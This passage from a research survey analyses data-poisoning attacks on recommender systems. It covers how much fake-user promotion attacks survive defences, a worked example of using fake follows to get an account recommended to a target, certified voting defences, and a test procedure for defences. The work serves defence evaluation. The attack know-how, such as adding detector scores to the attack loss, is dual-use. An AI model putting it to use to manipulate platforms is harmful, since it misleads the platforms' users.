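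These figures are hard to interpret without the hit ratio on clean data, since some users would have seen the target films anyway. The comparison of defences omits that value, but it can be calculated from another result in the paper. RevAdv raised LightGCN's HR@10 by 22% over clean data, to 0.0186, so the clean value must be about 0.0186/1.22, or 0.0152. This means about 92 users saw a target film before the attack and 156 saw one after it. PamaCF, the best defence, reduced that to 130, removing only 26 of the 64 users the attack had added.

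The next table shows the share of SharpAP's gain that remained under each defence. The first two rows use clean values inferred in this way, with a 16% rise for BPR. The last two rows cover the attack that promotes popular films to women but not to men, for which Xie and colleagues report clean values.

| Victim and goal | PCA | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, all users | 83% | 94% | 60% |
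| BPR, all users | 74% | 63% | 52% |
| LightGCN, women only | 87% | 81% | 62% |
| BPR, women only | 57% | 67% | 49% |

PamaCF was the best defence in every case, but it left about half or more of the attack's effect. On LightGCN, SharpAP still reached more users against PamaCF than RevAdv did with no defence. APT changed the number of users reached there by about four, which could easily be noise.

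The shares are also approximate because the calculation assumes that a defence doesn't change how often the target films are recommended on clean data, when in fact it can. If PamaCF lowered the films' hit ratio on clean data, for example, the attack would have kept more of its effect than the table indicates.

Xie and colleagues explain SharpAP's resistance with a plot of user vectors, in which RevAdv's fake users form tight clusters and SharpAP's are scattered among real users. This difference doesn't explain the results on LightGCN, where PCA removed only about 6% of RevAdv's gain, compared with 17% of SharpAP's, even though tight clusters should be easier for PCA to catch. Scattered vectors may still make fake users harder to spot in general.

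None of these attacks was designed to counter the defence. SharpAP's profiles came from an undefended WRMF surrogate, so an attacker who knew about PamaCF might keep more than 60%.

### Would a degree-based predictor help?

Another option is to combine predictors that rely on different signals, so that an attacker has to mislead all of them. Preferential attachment seems a natural candidate because it mostly survived the attack on SEAL, although that attack aimed to change SEAL's predictions. An attacker who knows that a node's degree matters can simply raise it.

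Suppose a social network recommends an account to Terry only if it shares at least 10 neighbours with Terry and has at least 100 links in total. Sammy has 30 links and shares no neighbours with Terry. By following ten accounts that Terry follows, Sammy meets the first condition and reaches 40 links. Following any 60 other accounts meets the second condition, and Sammy never has to repeat those 60 follows for another target.

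The condition burdens honest users far more. If the degrees on Trappolini and colleagues' Twitter graph are lognormal, a minimum of 100 links would exclude about 79% of accounts, including nearly every newcomer. Counting only followers would make the condition harder to meet, but fake accounts can follow Sammy too.

Averaging the two scores would be worse than setting a minimum for each. Every edge that gives Sammy a neighbour in common with Terry also raises Sammy's degree, so it would improve both scores. Sammy could also make up for a lack of shared neighbours by adding links to anyone. Preferential attachment would also make the recommendations less accurate, because it performs poorly when the non-links are as popular as the links.

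A second predictor helps only if the changes that mislead the first one have little effect on the second, and if misleading the second takes a lot of time or money. Researchers could test the first condition with the measure C, which compares the effects of real edge flips. To meet the second condition, the predictor could use signals that are slow or expensive to fake, such as confirmed purchases or months of ordinary activity. Those signals also put honest newcomers at a disadvantage, so a platform might use them to limit a new account's influence on other people's recommendations, without changing what the new user sees.

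### Guarantees for a given number of fake users

Most defences come with no guarantee, so a new attack may defeat them. Jia and colleagues tried to end this cycle with PORE, which gives a bound that holds however the attacker designs the fake profiles. It builds on bagging, a method that *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2016) had already suggested as a possible defence. PORE works as follows:

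1. Draw a random sample of s users and train a recommender on their ratings alone.
2. Repeat this many times. The experiments used up to 100,000 recommenders.
3. Let each recommender vote for items, and recommend the ten with the most votes.
4. Calculate how many of a user's relevant items must stay in the top ten if there are at most e fake users, whatever they rate.

The guarantee depends on how many samples contain no fake users. MovieLens-100k has 943 users, and each sample contains 200 of them by default. About 79% of the samples are clean with one fake user, 49% with three, and 9% with ten.

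The bound falls just as quickly. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* compared PORE with its own method, which also deletes users and ratings at random but assumes that each fake user rates at most ten films. The table gives the certified precision, the share of the ten recommended films that are certain to be relevant.

| Fake users | PORE | Node-aware bi-smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 |
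| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

Ten fake users are about 1% of the number of real users, which is the attack budget in Xie and colleagues' experiments. With ten fake users, PORE guarantees an average of at least 0.15 relevant films per list of ten. The actual recommendations would probably be much better, because few attacks come close to the worst case.

Voting does not necessarily make recommendations less accurate. Without an attack, PORE lowered an item-based recommender's precision on MovieLens-1M from 0.270 to 0.263 but raised BPR's from 0.324 to 0.363. The larger drawback is the amount of computation, which grows with the number of users. If 1% of users are fake, samples can have no more than 69 users each if at least half of them are to contain no fake users. PORE's recommenders vote only for users in their own sample, so giving a million users an average of 100 votes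 each would take about 1.4 million recommenders.

PORE's guarantee also doesn't cover promotion attacks, which matter most here. It limits how much fake users can damage the recommendations overall, but not how many people see a promoted item. Even if nine of the ten films on every list were guaranteed to stay, the tenth could be the attacker's film for every user. Jia and colleagues leave a bound on promotion to future work. Research on certificates for graph models has continued, for example in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), but a recommender needs a certificate that limits the target item's hit ratio.

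### How to test a defence

The gaps in these experiments suggest a procedure for testing a defended recommender:

1. **Measure the clean hit ratio twice**, once with the defence and once without it. Use the same target items and include unpopular ones.
2. **Compute the attack on several surrogates.** WRMF, LightGCN and an item-based formula would cover three quite different designs. Repeat the test with only part of the interaction data, to see what hiding the rest achieves.
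3. **Include simple attacks with the same number of accounts and interactions.** These should include random profiles, profiles of popular items, and a popular trigger paired with the target. If they do as well as the surrogate-based attack, hiding the model offers no protection.
4. **Retrain the victim from scratch on each poisoned dataset**, with several random seeds. The detector should also run again, since fake users can change what it treats as normal.
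5. **Measure ranks.** HR@K at several values of K shows who sees the target, and the median rank shows whether it is just outside the list.
6. **Let the attacker know the defence.** Against a detector, the attacker can add the average suspicion score of the fake profiles to the attack loss. Against adversarial training, the surrogate should use the same training method, because attacks on image models transferred better between models with similar defences. An attacker like AGAS should also see the lists that its own accounts receive.
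7. **Report the cost to honest users by length of history**, including those with fewer than five interactions. Both recommendation quality and false alarms matter.

The main result should be the share of the attack's gain that survives:

(HR after the attack − clean HR, both with the defence) / (HR after the attack − clean HR, both without it)

Evaluations should report how each defence performs against the strongest attack tested, and the attacks tested should include simple ones. An average over attacks would hide the weakness that a real attacker would look for.
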